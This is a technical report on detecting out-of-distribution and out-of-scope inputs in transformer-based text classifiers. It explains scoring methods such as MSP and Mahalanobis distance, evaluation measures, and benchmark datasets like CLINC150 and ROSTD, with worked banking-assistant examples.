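# Out-of-distribution detection in text classifiers built on pretrained transformers

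## The task, the kinds of unfamiliar text and the measures of success

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that fall outside what a classifier's training data covered, so that a system can decline to answer, ask the user a question or pass the case to a person. For example, a banking assistant might use a classifier to sort every message into one of three actions, which are transferring money, paying a bill and reporting fraud. Sorting requests into a fixed list of actions is called intent classification, and a request that matches nothing on the list is called out-of-scope. If a customer types "what is in my accounts?", no label fits, because the bank never built a balance lookup. No label fits a line of poetry either. Without a detector, the assistant will treat both messages as requests for one of its three actions, and may well respond with a transfer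 form.

Banks should expect messages like the first. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, point out that out-of-scope requests are inevitable because most users only partly know what such an assistant supports. They also argue that the two possible mistakes differ in severity, since accepting an out-of-scope request gives the user a wrong reply, while rejecting a legitimate one leads to a fallback message and another try.

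### From a text to a score

The classifiers in this report start from a pretrained transformer, a neural network that turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector. The network has already been trained to predict missing or next words in a very large body of general text. An encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, reads the whole text at once, while a decoder-only model, such as LLaMA, reads from left to right and predicts the next token. Both kinds can produce an embedding, a single vector that represents the whole text, usually taken from one of the last layers. For encoders, this is usually the vector at a special marker placed before the first word. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) used LLaMA's vector for the last token, the only one the model computes from the entire text.

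To make a classifier out of an encoder, developers put a small classification layer on top and then fine-tune, which means that they continue training on their own labelled examples. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, write the arrangement out for five encoders. The encoder produces an embedding $h$ of 768 numbers. The classification layer computes $Wh + b$, which gives one number, a logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

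$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

These probabilities always sum to one over the $K$ known classes, so the classifier must assign the poem to one of them. The formula has no term for "none of these". Even if the three logits are equal, each class gets a probability of one third, and the software still picks one.

One remedy is to add a class for everything else. Larson and colleagues tried this with BERT and 150 intents, on the dataset now known as CLINC150. The extra class caught 40.3% of the out-of-scope test queries when the training data included 100 out-of-scope examples, and 59.2% when it included 250. Accuracy on supported requests stayed above 96% in both cases. A plain threshold on the classifier's probability caught 52.3% without any out-of-scope training examples, although the threshold was chosen using validation data that included some. Good out-of-scope examples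 are also hard to collect. Only about 69% of the queries that Larson and colleagues solicited as out-of-scope turned out to be so. Users can also type something different from whatever a developer collects. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, give this difficulty as a reason to train on in-distribution data alone.

Most detectors leave the classes as they are and add a score and a threshold. The OOD score $d(x)$ rises as the input $x$ becomes more unfamiliar. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) reject an input if $d(x) \geq \theta$, where $\theta$ is the threshold, and accept it otherwise. Some other papers flip the sign so that a high score means familiar, which only reverses the inequality. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection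 in NLP*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) describe a large family of methods as a composition of two functions, one that extracts a representation and one that maps the representation to a score. Developers can change either function and keep the other.

The simplest OOD score is one minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top class, and is computed from the classifier's existing output. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed MSP in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes MSP as a baseline that is still nontrivial to beat.

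Suppose the request "move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" produces the logits 5, 1 and 0 for transfer, bill and fraud. The exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 152.1, so the top probability is 148.4 / 152.1 = 0.976 and the OOD score is 0.024. Suppose "what is in my accounts?" produces 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so the top probability is 0.665 and the score is 0.335. A threshold of 0.3 correctly accepts the first message and rejects the second.

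Suppose the line of poetry produces logits of −3, −7 and −8. All three are low, but softmax depends only on the gaps between them, which are the same as in the transfer request (4 and 1). The poem therefore also gets 0.976, and the assistant accepts it. A high MSP means that one class fits much better than the others, but that class may not fit the text at all.

Real classifiers can also assign high probabilities to unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits and found a mean top probability of 91%. In a banking example, Zhang and colleagues took a request asking when a water bill is due, an intent they had removed from the supported list. They masked the words it shared most often with a supported intent about bill balances, leaving little apart from "what day" and "my water". RoBERTa still assigned the request to the bill-balance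 intent with probability 0.84.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that classifiers made of ReLU units (which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero) almost always give high-confidence predictions far from their training data. Such a network is piecewise linear, so far enough out in a given direction, its logits and the gaps between them grow in proportion to distance. If logits of 2, 1 and 0 grow to 20, 10 and 0, for example, the top probability rises from 0.665 to more than 0.9999. The theorem does not cover BERT, which uses a smooth activation function and rescales its vectors at every layer, but it is a good reason not to expect confidence to fall automatically with distance.

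MSP can still be useful for detection when its absolute value is badly misleading, because a detector only needs a score that tends to be higher for one group of inputs than the other. The digit network gave noise images an average MSP of 91%, but it gave real digits a higher average, and a random digit had a higher MSP than a random noise image about 90% of the time.

### What counts as foreign

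In-distribution (ID) text comes from the same source and the same set of classes as the classifier's own training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) text comes from another source or belongs to none of the training classes. The definition does not depend on the pretraining corpus, as Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) state explicitly in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*. Even if the line of poetry appeared many times in RoBERTa's pretraining data, it is still OOD for the bank's classifier. A pretrained network can therefore produce a good embedding for a text that its classification layer has no label for.

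OOD texts differ in how far they lie from the training data. Far-OOD text comes from another domain or task, while near-OOD text comes from the same domain but belongs to an unseen class. In Liu and colleagues' examples, "Who was the first American in space?" is far-OOD for a film-review sentiment classifier, and a question about account balances is near-OOD for a money-transfer system. In the opening example, the poem is far-OOD and the balance question is near-OOD.

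The near kind is harder to catch, and Zhang and colleagues measured by how much in one setting. They gave RoBERTa five training examples for each of ten banking intents. The detector caught 97.0% of requests from outside banking, but only 78.4% of requests for banking services that the system did not support, with the same accuracy of 83.8% on supported requests. (They call the unsupported banking requests "ID-OOS", where ID stands for "in-domain". In the vocabulary used here those requests are near-OOD.)

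The 97% is probably not the figure that matters most for a deployed assistant. Arora, Huang and He (2021) argue in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* that users generally know what a system is for and seldom send it inputs meant for a different task. If they are right, the assistant will receive far more balance questions than poems.

Arora and colleagues draw another distinction, based on what has changed in the text. They assume that a text's features divide into semantic features, which vary with the label, and background features, which do not. In sentiment classification of film reviews, "best" and "beautifully" are semantic features, while "movie" is a background feature. Semantic shift changes what the text is about so that no known label fits, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. Background shift changes the style or source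 but leaves the labels valid. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on IMDB film reviews may receive GoodReads book reviews, which are still either positive or negative.

This division has a consequence for MSP that one can derive in two steps. Write $\phi_s$ for the semantic features and $\phi_b$ for the background features. If the two are independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_b \mid y)\, p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(y)$$

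By assumption, the background does not depend on the label, so $p(\phi_b \mid y)$ is the same for every class and cancels when the probabilities are normalized, leaving only $p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(y)$. Background shift therefore does not affect an ideal classifier's probabilities or any score computed from them.

Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, a set of short film-review snippets, and tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses. MSP ranked a random Yelp review as more foreign than a random SST-2 snippet only 57.5% of the time, where a coin flip gives 50%, so it was nearly useless for detecting the new source. Yet the classifier labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, against 93.8% of the SST-2 snippets, so rejecting the reviews would have discarded mostly correct answers. In other cases, background shift lowers accuracy and a warning would be useful. For example, a model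 fine-tuned on SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 90.1% accuracy to 67.5% on RTE, a dataset for much the same task from a different domain.

Researchers therefore disagree about whether a test should count background shift as OOD. Zhou and colleagues do not treat IMDB and SST-2 as OOD relative to each other, since both contain film reviews with the same two labels. Uppaal and colleagues use the same pair to test background shift. The bank's assistant should carry out "yo can u shift 100 to savings" because it is a transfer request, even though its style differs from everything in a tidy training set. The balance question is nearly pure semantic shift, and the poem shifts in both meaning and style.

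### Foreign inputs and ordinary mistakes

A classifier can also misclassify ID inputs. Suppose that a customer writes "send 40 dollars to the electric company", and the classifier predicts "transfer money" with a score of 0.52, although the training data contains many such messages under "pay a bill". A careful assistant might ask the customer to confirm, but a perfect OOD detector would accept the message because it is ID. Conversely, the SST-2 classifier may label a Yelp review correctly even though the review is OOD.

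Hendrycks and Gimpel use MSP for both problems but treat them separately, and their results show that success at one does not guarantee success at the other. On IMDB, with a simple classifier over averaged word vectors, a correctly classified review had a higher MSP than a misclassified one 82% of the time, and an IMDB review had a higher MSP than a product review from another dataset 95% of the time. With a similar classifier on posts from 15 newsgroups, a correctly classified post had a higher MSP than a misclassified one 89% of the time, but a post from those newsgroups had a higher MSP than one from five held-out newsgroups only 75% of the time.

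Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, turn this mismatch into a general objection. They argue that scoring by uncertainty confuses being uncertain with being OOD, and that scoring by distance between embeddings confuses being far away with being OOD. They hold that the resulting errors are irreducible, even with larger models, more data or combinations of the two kinds of score. The electric-company message illustrates the first confusion. A valid transfer request worded so unusually that its embedding lies far from all the others would illustrate the second. The objection seems right as a matter of definition. How much the problem harms detection on text is an empirical question, and depends heavily on which foreign texts turn up.

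### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of OOD detection. If 99 of every 100 messages are ID, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate but detects no OOD messages. Researchers mostly report four other measures, which can all be computed for a small example. Suppose four ID texts have OOD scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three OOD texts have scores of 3.5, 5 and 6.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD text scores higher than a random ID text. The example has 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. The OOD text at 3.5 scores higher than three of the ID texts, and the OOD texts at 5 and 6 each score higher than all four. That puts 11 of the 12 pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.917. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5. The percentages quoted above for MSP, such as the 57.5% on Yelp, are AUROCs. AUROC doesn't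 depend on a threshold, so it measures the ranking as a whole but doesn't show how the detector performs at the threshold a bank would choose.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how common each kind of text is. With OOD as the class to find, recall is the share of OOD texts that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged texts that are OOD. In order from the highest score down, precision is 1/1 at the first OOD text, 2/2 at the second, and 3/4 at the third, because the ID text that scored 4 ranks above it. The average of the three, a standard estimate of the area, is 0.917, which matches the AUROC here by coincidence. If every ID text is replaced with ten copies, the AUROC stays at 0.917, but ten ID texts now score above the last OOD text, so the third precision drops to 3/13 and the AUPR to 0.744.

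An AUPR is hard to interpret without knowing which class was treated as positive. Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on IMDB and tested it against SST-2 with the Mahalanobis score (a distance from the embedding to the nearest class mean). The AUPR was 0.996 with ID as the positive class and 0.231 with OOD as the positive class. The AUROC for the same test was 0.893. The wide gap between the two AUPRs suggests that the ID reviews far outnumbered the OOD texts.

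The remaining two measures each fix a threshold and report the rate of one kind of error. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only four ID texts, accepting 95% means accepting all four, so the threshold must lie just above 4. The detector then also accepts the OOD text at 3.5, and the FPR95 is 1/3, or 33%. The false alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects when its threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. Here that means catching all three, so the threshold drops to 3.5, the detector rejects the ID text at 4, and the rate is 1/4, or 25%. Lower is better for both. For the bank, FPR95 is the share of unsupported requests it accepts when it turns away one legitimate customer in twenty.

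The literature uses nearly the same names for these two quantities. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, use "FAR95" to mean the false alarm rate, while Zhou and colleagues use it to mean FPR95. The usage in six papers is as follows.

| Paper | Name in the paper | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | FAR95 | false alarm rate at 95% detection |
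| Arora and colleagues | FAR95 | false alarm rate at 95% detection |
| Zhou and colleagues | FAR95 | FPR95 |
| Uppaal and colleagues | FPR95 | FPR95 |
| Liu and colleagues | FAR@95 | FPR95 |
| Podolskiy and colleagues | FPR@95 with a subscript for the positive class | both, in separate columns |

Confusing the two measures can change which method looks better. Podolskiy and colleagues tested a convolutional network, an older design without transformer pretraining, on CLINC150. Switching from MSP to the Mahalanobis score cut the network's false alarm rate, the share of customers wrongly turned away, from 26.4% to 16.4%. Its FPR95, the share of foreign requests wrongly let in, rose slightly from 24.4% to 27.8%, though that difference is not much larger than the variation between their runs. If two papers reported these measures under similar column headings, a reader could mistakenly compare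 the 16.4% in one with the 24.4% in the other.

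## Test sets for unfamiliar text and what each can show

All of these measures need test texts already labelled as ID or OOD, and the same detector can look excellent or nearly useless depending on where the OOD texts came from. Researchers get OOD texts in two ways. Some collect requests written by people that a particular system doesn't support. Others take existing labelled data and treat part of it as OOD, either a second dataset or a few classes from the dataset that supplies the ID texts.

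### Requests collected as out-of-scope

Larson and colleagues built CLINC150 to resemble what people type to an assistant. They asked paid crowd workers for questions and commands on broad topics, then grouped these by hand into intents. Other workers wrote more queries by rephrasing examples or responding to scenarios. The final dataset has 150 intents in ten domains, each with 100 training, 20 validation and 30 test queries. All of a worker's queries went into the same split, so a classifier could not improve its test score by recognising a worker's phrasing from the training data.

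Workers wrote some of the 1,200 out-of-scope queries by mistake, when they were aiming for one of the 150 intents but wrote something that matched none of them. The rest came from prompts on topics found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four queries per prompt. Typical queries are "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". Larson and colleagues used 1,000 of the queries for testing, 100 for training and 100 for validation.

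The first classifiers tested on these out-of-scope queries did badly. FastText, a shallow network that averages embeddings of short word sequences, detected 9.7% of the queries when it had an extra class for them. The dialogue toolkit Rasa had the highest recall in any set-up, 66.0%, with 250 out-of-scope training examples.

The in-scope and out-of-scope queries in CLINC150 are similar in style because they were crowdsourced in the same way. The dataset therefore tests semantic shift with little background shift, and it can't show how well a detector works when the style changes. Every query is in lower case without final punctuation. Larson and colleagues note in the dataset's repository that every query is in English and expresses a single intent, so the data doesn't include, for example, a bank customer asking for a balance and a transfer in one message.

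*Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora and colleagues, 2019) introduces ROSTD, a dataset of 4,590 OOD sentences written by annotators. The work started from about 43,000 English requests in 12 classes, such as setting an alarm or finding out the weather. The annotators saw examples of every class and wrote sentences that fitted none of them. The sentences had to be grammatical and make sense, because gibberish would have made the test trivial. Two other people judged each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. About 34% of the sentences are underspecified queries, 28% are subjective questions ("What color goes well with navy blue?") and 21% ask for actions the system can't perform ("fix a pot of coffee"), with some sentences in more than one category.

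ROSTD probably consists mostly of far-OOD text, since a subject like navy blue is far from alarms and weather. With the small recurrent networks of 2019, the difference between good and bad methods was clearer on ROSTD than on the SNIPS dataset. With RoBERTa, Podolskiy and colleagues measured AUROCs on ROSTD of 99.3% for MSP and 99.8% for the Mahalanobis score, which leaves very little room to compare methods.

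Neither dataset contains logged traffic from a working assistant. ROSTD's annotators also knew which intents were supported, unlike most real customers.

### Classes held out of one dataset

Most labelled datasets have no out-of-scope texts, but a researcher can create some by removing a few classes from the training data and treating their test examples as OOD. SNIPS, a set of roughly 15,000 requests in seven intents, is a common choice for this. Gangal and colleagues kept enough intents to cover at least 75% of the training examples (or 25%, in a harder version), removed the others, and averaged their results over five random splits. With CLINC150, a researcher can do the same within a domain by training on some of the banking or travel intents and holding back the rest.

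Holding out classes is the public design closest to the bank's balance question. ID and OOD texts share a source and a format and are usually similar in length, so the shift is almost purely semantic. The design doesn't test background shift, and it covers only a narrow part of what users might ask. Larson and colleagues criticize it because held-out classes form only a few coherent groups. If the bank removes "report fraud" from training, it gets many OOD test messages about fraud but none about mortgages, opening hours or the weather.

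Results also depend heavily on which classes are treated as known. On SNIPS, RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis score had an average FPR95 of 11.2%, but the standard deviation was 10.5 points. Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the variation to splits that separate related intents. For example, the task is hard when SearchScreenEvent is a known intent and SearchCreativeWork is a foreign one. The test set has only 700 requests, which also adds noise.

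News Category, a collection of HuffPost headlines, has the same problem less visibly, because papers divide it differently. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues trained on the five most frequent classes and treated the other 36 as out-of-distribution. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) merged similar classes until 17 remained, then trained on seven. They reached an AUROC of 80.1% with a fine-tuned RoBERTa and a score based on the distance to the nearest training texts. Uppaal and colleagues reached 92.5% with the same kind of model and score on a third split. Training details also differ, so the split may not explain the whole gap, but the two figures are not comparable as results on a single benchmark.

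The breadth of the classes probably matters as well. The 20 Newsgroups dataset contains posts from discussion groups under a few broad headings. Baran and colleagues trained on one heading at a time (computers, politics or sports) and treated the other two as foreign, and MSP reached AUROCs of 90% to 96%. Zhou and colleagues held out one random group and trained on the other 19, and MSP reached only 76.4%, even though they used a larger RoBERTa. A group about one make of computer is much harder to recognise as foreign when the training data includes groups about other computers.

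### Whole datasets paired with each other

Pairing datasets is the easiest design. Zhou and colleagues trained on one of four datasets: SST-2, IMDB, 20 Newsgroups, or TREC-10, which sorts questions by the type of answer they seek. They used the datasets for other tasks as OOD data, along with sentence pairs from RTE and MNLI and the English side of two translation datasets. They required that no OOD text belong to an ID class, and checked this by reading label descriptions and samples of the texts.

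The rule guarantees semantic shift, but much else changes too. By Baran and colleagues' counts, SST-2 snippets average about 10 words and IMDB reviews 231, while newsgroup posts average between 219 and 407 depending on the heading. A detector that only counted words would probably separate most SST-2 snippets from most newsgroup posts. Unless researchers remove them, newsgroup posts also include sender and subject lines, which no film review has.

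High scores on such pairs are therefore weak evidence that a detector can handle near-OOD text. Zhou and colleagues' best detector for 20 Newsgroups had an average AUROC of 98.9% against other datasets and 78.5% against a held-out newsgroup. For TREC-10, the same detector fell from 99.3% to 76.6%. Uppaal and colleagues found an even wider gap with a RoBERTa model they had not fine-tuned. Its Mahalanobis score separated 20 Newsgroups perfectly, or almost perfectly, from seven other datasets, but its AUROC on held-out news classes was 55.0%, barely better than chance.

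Pairs drawn from the same task, such as IMDB and SST-2, test background shift but not semantic shift.

### How much surface cues give away

One way to check whether a test set is easy is to train a very simple model on labeled examples from it. Arora and colleagues trained a logistic regression on word counts, which ignore word order, to tell ID from OOD texts. They used 80% of the test data for training and scored the model on the remaining 20%. The table compares some of its AUROCs with those of RoBERTa's MSP, which uses no OOD training examples.

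| Training data | Foreign data | RoBERTa MSP | Word counts, trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp | 57.5% | 99.8% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 82.6% | 100.0% |
| SNLI | RTE | 78.7% | 99.8% |
| DBPedia, 4 classes | DBPedia, other 10 classes | 88.8% | 99.6% |
| News Category, 5 classes | News Category, other 36 classes | 78.9% | 72.0% |
| IMDB | IMDB reviews with small edits that reverse the sentiment | 63.7% | 77.5% |

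Arora and colleagues built twelve same-task pairs from sentiment and inference datasets, and detection based on word counts scored at least 96.7% on all of them. Pairs from different tasks differ in more ways, so they are presumably at least as easy to tell apart. Holding out classes from a single dataset makes the test harder only if the classes share a vocabulary. Classes of news headlines largely do, but the classes of DBPedia, a dataset of Wikipedia text, evidently don't.

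These results show that the data contain surface cues, but they don't show that a detector relies on them. MSP almost completely failed to distinguish SST-2 from Yelp, even though the words were enough to tell them apart. Vocabulary is also a legitimate signal to some extent, because a request about mortgages contains different words from a request about transfers. Cues that won't be present when the detector is in use, such as length and formatting, are more worrying.

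Baran and colleagues trained a classifier on news headlines of about 10 words and tested it on two sets of film reviews. MSP had an AUROC of 96.6% on the long IMDB reviews and 84.2% on the SST-2 snippets, which are as short as the headlines. Baran and colleagues suggest that the shortness of the snippets explains the difference. Snippets and full reviews differ in other ways too, but both are about films, so topic alone can't explain the gap.

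For the other test, they pooled the words of each known news category and drew from the pool at random to make nonsense headlines of the original lengths. A person would reject these immediately. The best of eight detectors had an AUROC of 67.6%, and the other seven were between 50.6% and 60.7%. The scores seem to depend mostly on which words appear and very little on their order. A bank's detector might therefore fail to flag "did my friend send me 40 dollars" as unfamiliar, because it shares most of its words with a transfer request.

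Collected requests also contain such cues. Podolskiy and colleagues trained a word-count classifier on CLINC150's intents, without any OOD queries, and its MSP had an AUROC of 91.5%. However, its FPR95 was 43.9%, so a detector that uses only vocabulary still accepts almost half of the OOD queries.

### Wrong labels and close neighbours

Podolskiy and colleagues examined the worst errors of RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis score on CLINC150 and found that mislabelled queries caused the top ones. The dataset labels "Give me the weather forecast for today" as out-of-scope, although weather is one of its intents. It also labels a question about Jennifer Aniston's age with the intent for asking the assistant how old it is.

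In other errors, the label is correct and the detector is wrong. CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message but none for reading one, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message" as in-distribution (ID). This is a fair test because a deployed assistant would face similar requests. The errors on ROSTD included the same confusion between similar intents, as well as ID test requests worded unlike anything in the training data.

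Podolskiy and colleagues give examples and no count, but one can work out roughly how much label errors could matter. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the queries marked OOD are really ordinary ID queries. Each of those outranks a random ID query only half the time, so a detector whose true AUROC is $A$ gets a measured value of

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-\varepsilon)A + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

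RoBERTa's measured AUROC was 98.4%. A perfect detector ($A = 1$) would get the same figure if $\varepsilon$ were 3.2%, or 32 of the 1,000 test queries. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID queries, the perfect detector would accept about 30 of those 32, for an FPR95 of 3%. RoBERTa's measured FPR95 was 7.3%, so label errors of this kind can't explain all the accepted queries, and some must be OOD queries that RoBERTa wrongly accepted, like the text message. Still, two detectors that both score above 98% on CLINC150 may differ mainly in how they treat a few dozen queries with doubtful labels.

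### Test texts that the model has already read

A model's pretraining data may include public test sets. This is almost certain for DBPedia, whose text comes from Wikipedia, because BERT and RoBERTa were both trained on Wikipedia. IMDB and 20 Newsgroups are old enough to be in almost any large collection of web text. CLINC150 appeared in September 2019, after the original BERT and RoBERTa, but Larson and colleagues keep the full file, including test queries, in a public repository, so newer models may have been trained on it.

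Test texts that were in the transformer's pretraining data can still be OOD for the classifier. But the model may score them differently from new texts of the same kind, especially if the score is a likelihood. The error could go in either direction, depending on whether the pretraining data included the ID texts, the OOD texts or both. An easy check is to write a few dozen new texts of each kind and compare their scores with those of the public ones.

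### Assembling a test set for one's own classifier

No public test set matches a particular bank's list of intents, so anyone who deploys a detector needs some test data of their own. The following steps are based on the better practices above.

1. Collect near-OOD requests from logs, or from people who know only roughly what the system does. Limit how many come from one person or prompt. Have two people who know the intent list judge each request, and a third settle disagreements.
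2. Hold out classes as a supplement, over several splits. Include at least one split that separates close neighbours, and report each result as well as the average.
3. Add far-OOD texts of about the same length and format as real requests.
4. Collect valid requests in unfamiliar styles, such as misspelt or very long ones. Decide beforehand whether the detector should accept them, and report them separately.
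5. Score the set with text length alone and with a word-count classifier. If either comes close to the real detector, the set is too easy to show much.
6. Read the OOD texts that look most familiar to the detector and the ID texts that look most foreign, and correct wrong labels. When comparing detectors, do this for the errors of all of them, because fixing only one detector's errors favours that detector.
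7. Collect enough OOD texts for the decision at hand. If the detector accepts 10% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 100 texts and 2 points with 1,000.

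## Pretrained models compared with models trained without pretraining

A bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words, takes far less compute to run than a transformer, so a developer choosing between them would benefit from knowing how much better the transformer detects OOD text. Two studies compared older models with pretrained transformers on the same data. The transformers detected OOD text better in both, but the size of the advantage differed greatly between the studies, and neither study separated the effect of pretraining from other differences between the models.

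### Sentiment classifiers and far-OOD text

Hendrycks and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on SST-2 and used MSP as the OOD score. Their OOD data were newsgroup posts, image captions, the English side of a translation dataset, and sentence pairs from RTE and SNLI. All of these are far-OOD for a classifier trained on film reviews.

Most of the study's older models start from word2vec or GloVe word vectors, which give each word one vector regardless of context. The classifier then averages the vectors or feeds them to an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads one word at a time) or a ConvNet (a convolutional network that looks for patterns in short runs of words). The study covers thirteen models, and its appendix gives detection results for eleven of them. The means below are over the five OOD datasets.

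| Classifier | SST-2 accuracy | AUROC, newsgroups | False alarm rate at 95% detection, newsgroups | Mean AUROC | Mean false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6% | 17% | 100% | 54.2% | 88.4% |
| word2vec average | 81.4% | 19% | 100% | 51.8% | 86.2% |
| GloVe average | 80.3% | 30% | 100% | 64.5% | 76.9% |
| word2vec LSTM | 87.5% | 44% | 94% | 49.3% | 92.2% |
| GloVe LSTM | 87.4% | 59% | 90% | 60.4% | 85.4% |
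| word2vec ConvNet | 85.3% | 74% | 61% | 69.5% | 66.9% |
| GloVe ConvNet | 84.8% | 64% | 71% | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| DistilBERT | – | 82% | 39% | 83.1% | 42.5% |
| BERT Base | 91.9% | 83% | 35% | 88.1% | 33.0% |
| BERT Large | 93.6% | 87% | 29% | 88.4% | 30.5% |
| RoBERTa Large | 95.6% | 90% | 22% | 88.7% | 43.0% |

A detector that scores texts at random has a false alarm rate of 95%, because it has to reject 95% of all texts to catch 95% of the OOD ones. On newsgroup posts, the bag-of-words and averaging models did worse than chance on both AUROC and false alarm rate. The bag-of-words classifier's AUROC of 17% means that it was usually more confident about a post on motorcycles or computer hardware than about a film review. A false alarm rate of 100% means that at least one post in twenty got a confidence at least as high as the highest for any film review, so a threshold that catches 95% of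 the posts also rejects every review.

Text length may be part of the reason. If a bag-of-words model adds up a weight for every word, a 300-word post can reach a much more extreme total than a ten-word snippet. But length wouldn't explain why the models that average word2vec vectors did about as badly, since an average doesn't grow with length.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that models without pretraining often cannot detect OOD text reliably. This conclusion fits the bag-of-words, averaging and LSTM models, but the ConvNets did better than chance on all five datasets, with AUROCs between 61% and 77%. The pretrained transformers' AUROCs were between 80% and 93%.

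Even the transformers were far from usable at a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of the OOD texts. BERT Large had the lowest mean false alarm rate, and it still rejected 30.5% of film snippets. RoBERTa had the best mean AUROC but a higher false alarm rate than BERT Base, mainly because it rejected 61% of the film snippets when the OOD texts were captions and 65% when they were translation data. It ranked most of those OOD texts correctly but assigned very high confidence to a minority of them, so catching 95% required a threshold that also rejected many film snippets.

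### Intent classifiers

Podolskiy and colleagues compared encoders on the intent datasets CLINC150, ROSTD and SNIPS, and averaged each result over ten runs. Their LSTM and ConvNet take GloVe vectors as input. They also tried the distance-based Mahalanobis score.

| Encoder and score | CLINC150 AUROC | CLINC150 FPR95 | ROSTD AUROC | SNIPS AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, MSP | 91.5% | 43.9% | 94.2% | 92.4% |
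| LSTM, MSP | 90.9% | 50.7% | 73.7% | 81.7% |
| ConvNet, MSP | 94.1% | 24.4% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| ConvNet, Mahalanobis | 95.2% | 27.8% | 98.1% | 87.1% |
| RoBERTa, MSP | 97.1% | 12.5% | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 98.4% | 7.3% | 99.8% | 97.6% |

RoBERTa performed best on all three datasets, but its lead was much smaller than on SST-2. With MSP, it beat bag-of-words by 5.6 points of AUROC on CLINC150, compared with an average of 34.5 points for the sentiment classifiers. On SNIPS, its lead over the ConvNet with MSP was only 1.6 points, and each model's result had a standard deviation of more than 2 points.

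Part of the difference comes from how close the ConvNet's AUROC already was to the maximum. The GloVe ConvNet put 27.5% of pairs in the wrong order on the sentiment data and RoBERTa 11.3%, compared with 5.9% and 2.9% on CLINC150 with MSP. RoBERTa therefore cut ranking errors by roughly 50–60% in both studies. For a bank with requests like those in CLINC150, a few points of AUROC can still make a large difference. With the Mahalanobis score and a threshold that accepts 95% of supported requests, the ConvNet would accept 278 of every 1,000 unsupported requests and RoBERTa 73.

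Differences between the classes probably explain much of why bag-of-words did so well on CLINC150 and so badly on SST-2. An intent such as paying a bill has its own vocabulary, so a request with none of the expected words tends to get a low probability for all 150 intents. Positive and negative sentiment have no subject matter of their own. A post about motorcycles may contain "great" or "problem", and a two-class model only has to favor one class to give it a high probability.

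Even with the same pretrained model, the fine-tuning task has a large effect on confidence. In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned T5, an encoder-decoder transformer, on two datasets and then tested it on passages from novels. After training on SST-2, its mean top probability was 98% on SST-2 and 93% on the novels. After training on Yahoo questions in ten topics, it was 83% on the questions and 48% on the novels. They attribute the contrast to the difficulty of the training data, but the datasets also differ in the number and kind of classes, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

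Hendrycks and colleagues tested only MSP, which measures the classifier's confidence, and an encoder may represent a difference that this confidence doesn't reflect. On ROSTD, switching to the Mahalanobis score raised the ConvNet from 95.2% to 98.1%, most of the way to RoBERTa's 99.3% with MSP. On SNIPS, the same switch lowered the ConvNet from 93.7% to 87.1% but helped RoBERTa. Comparing encoders under a single score therefore partly measures how well that score suits each encoder.

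Both studies also varied the size of the transformer. In the sentiment experiments, moving from DistilBERT to BERT Base cut the mean false alarm rate by 9.5 points, and moving to BERT Large cut it by only another 2.5. Podolskiy and colleagues found that larger models did better on CLINC150 but only slightly better on ROSTD. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, worsened detection with MSP but had little effect on detection with the Mahalanobis score, so a bank that needs a small, fast model may do better with the Mahalanobis score.

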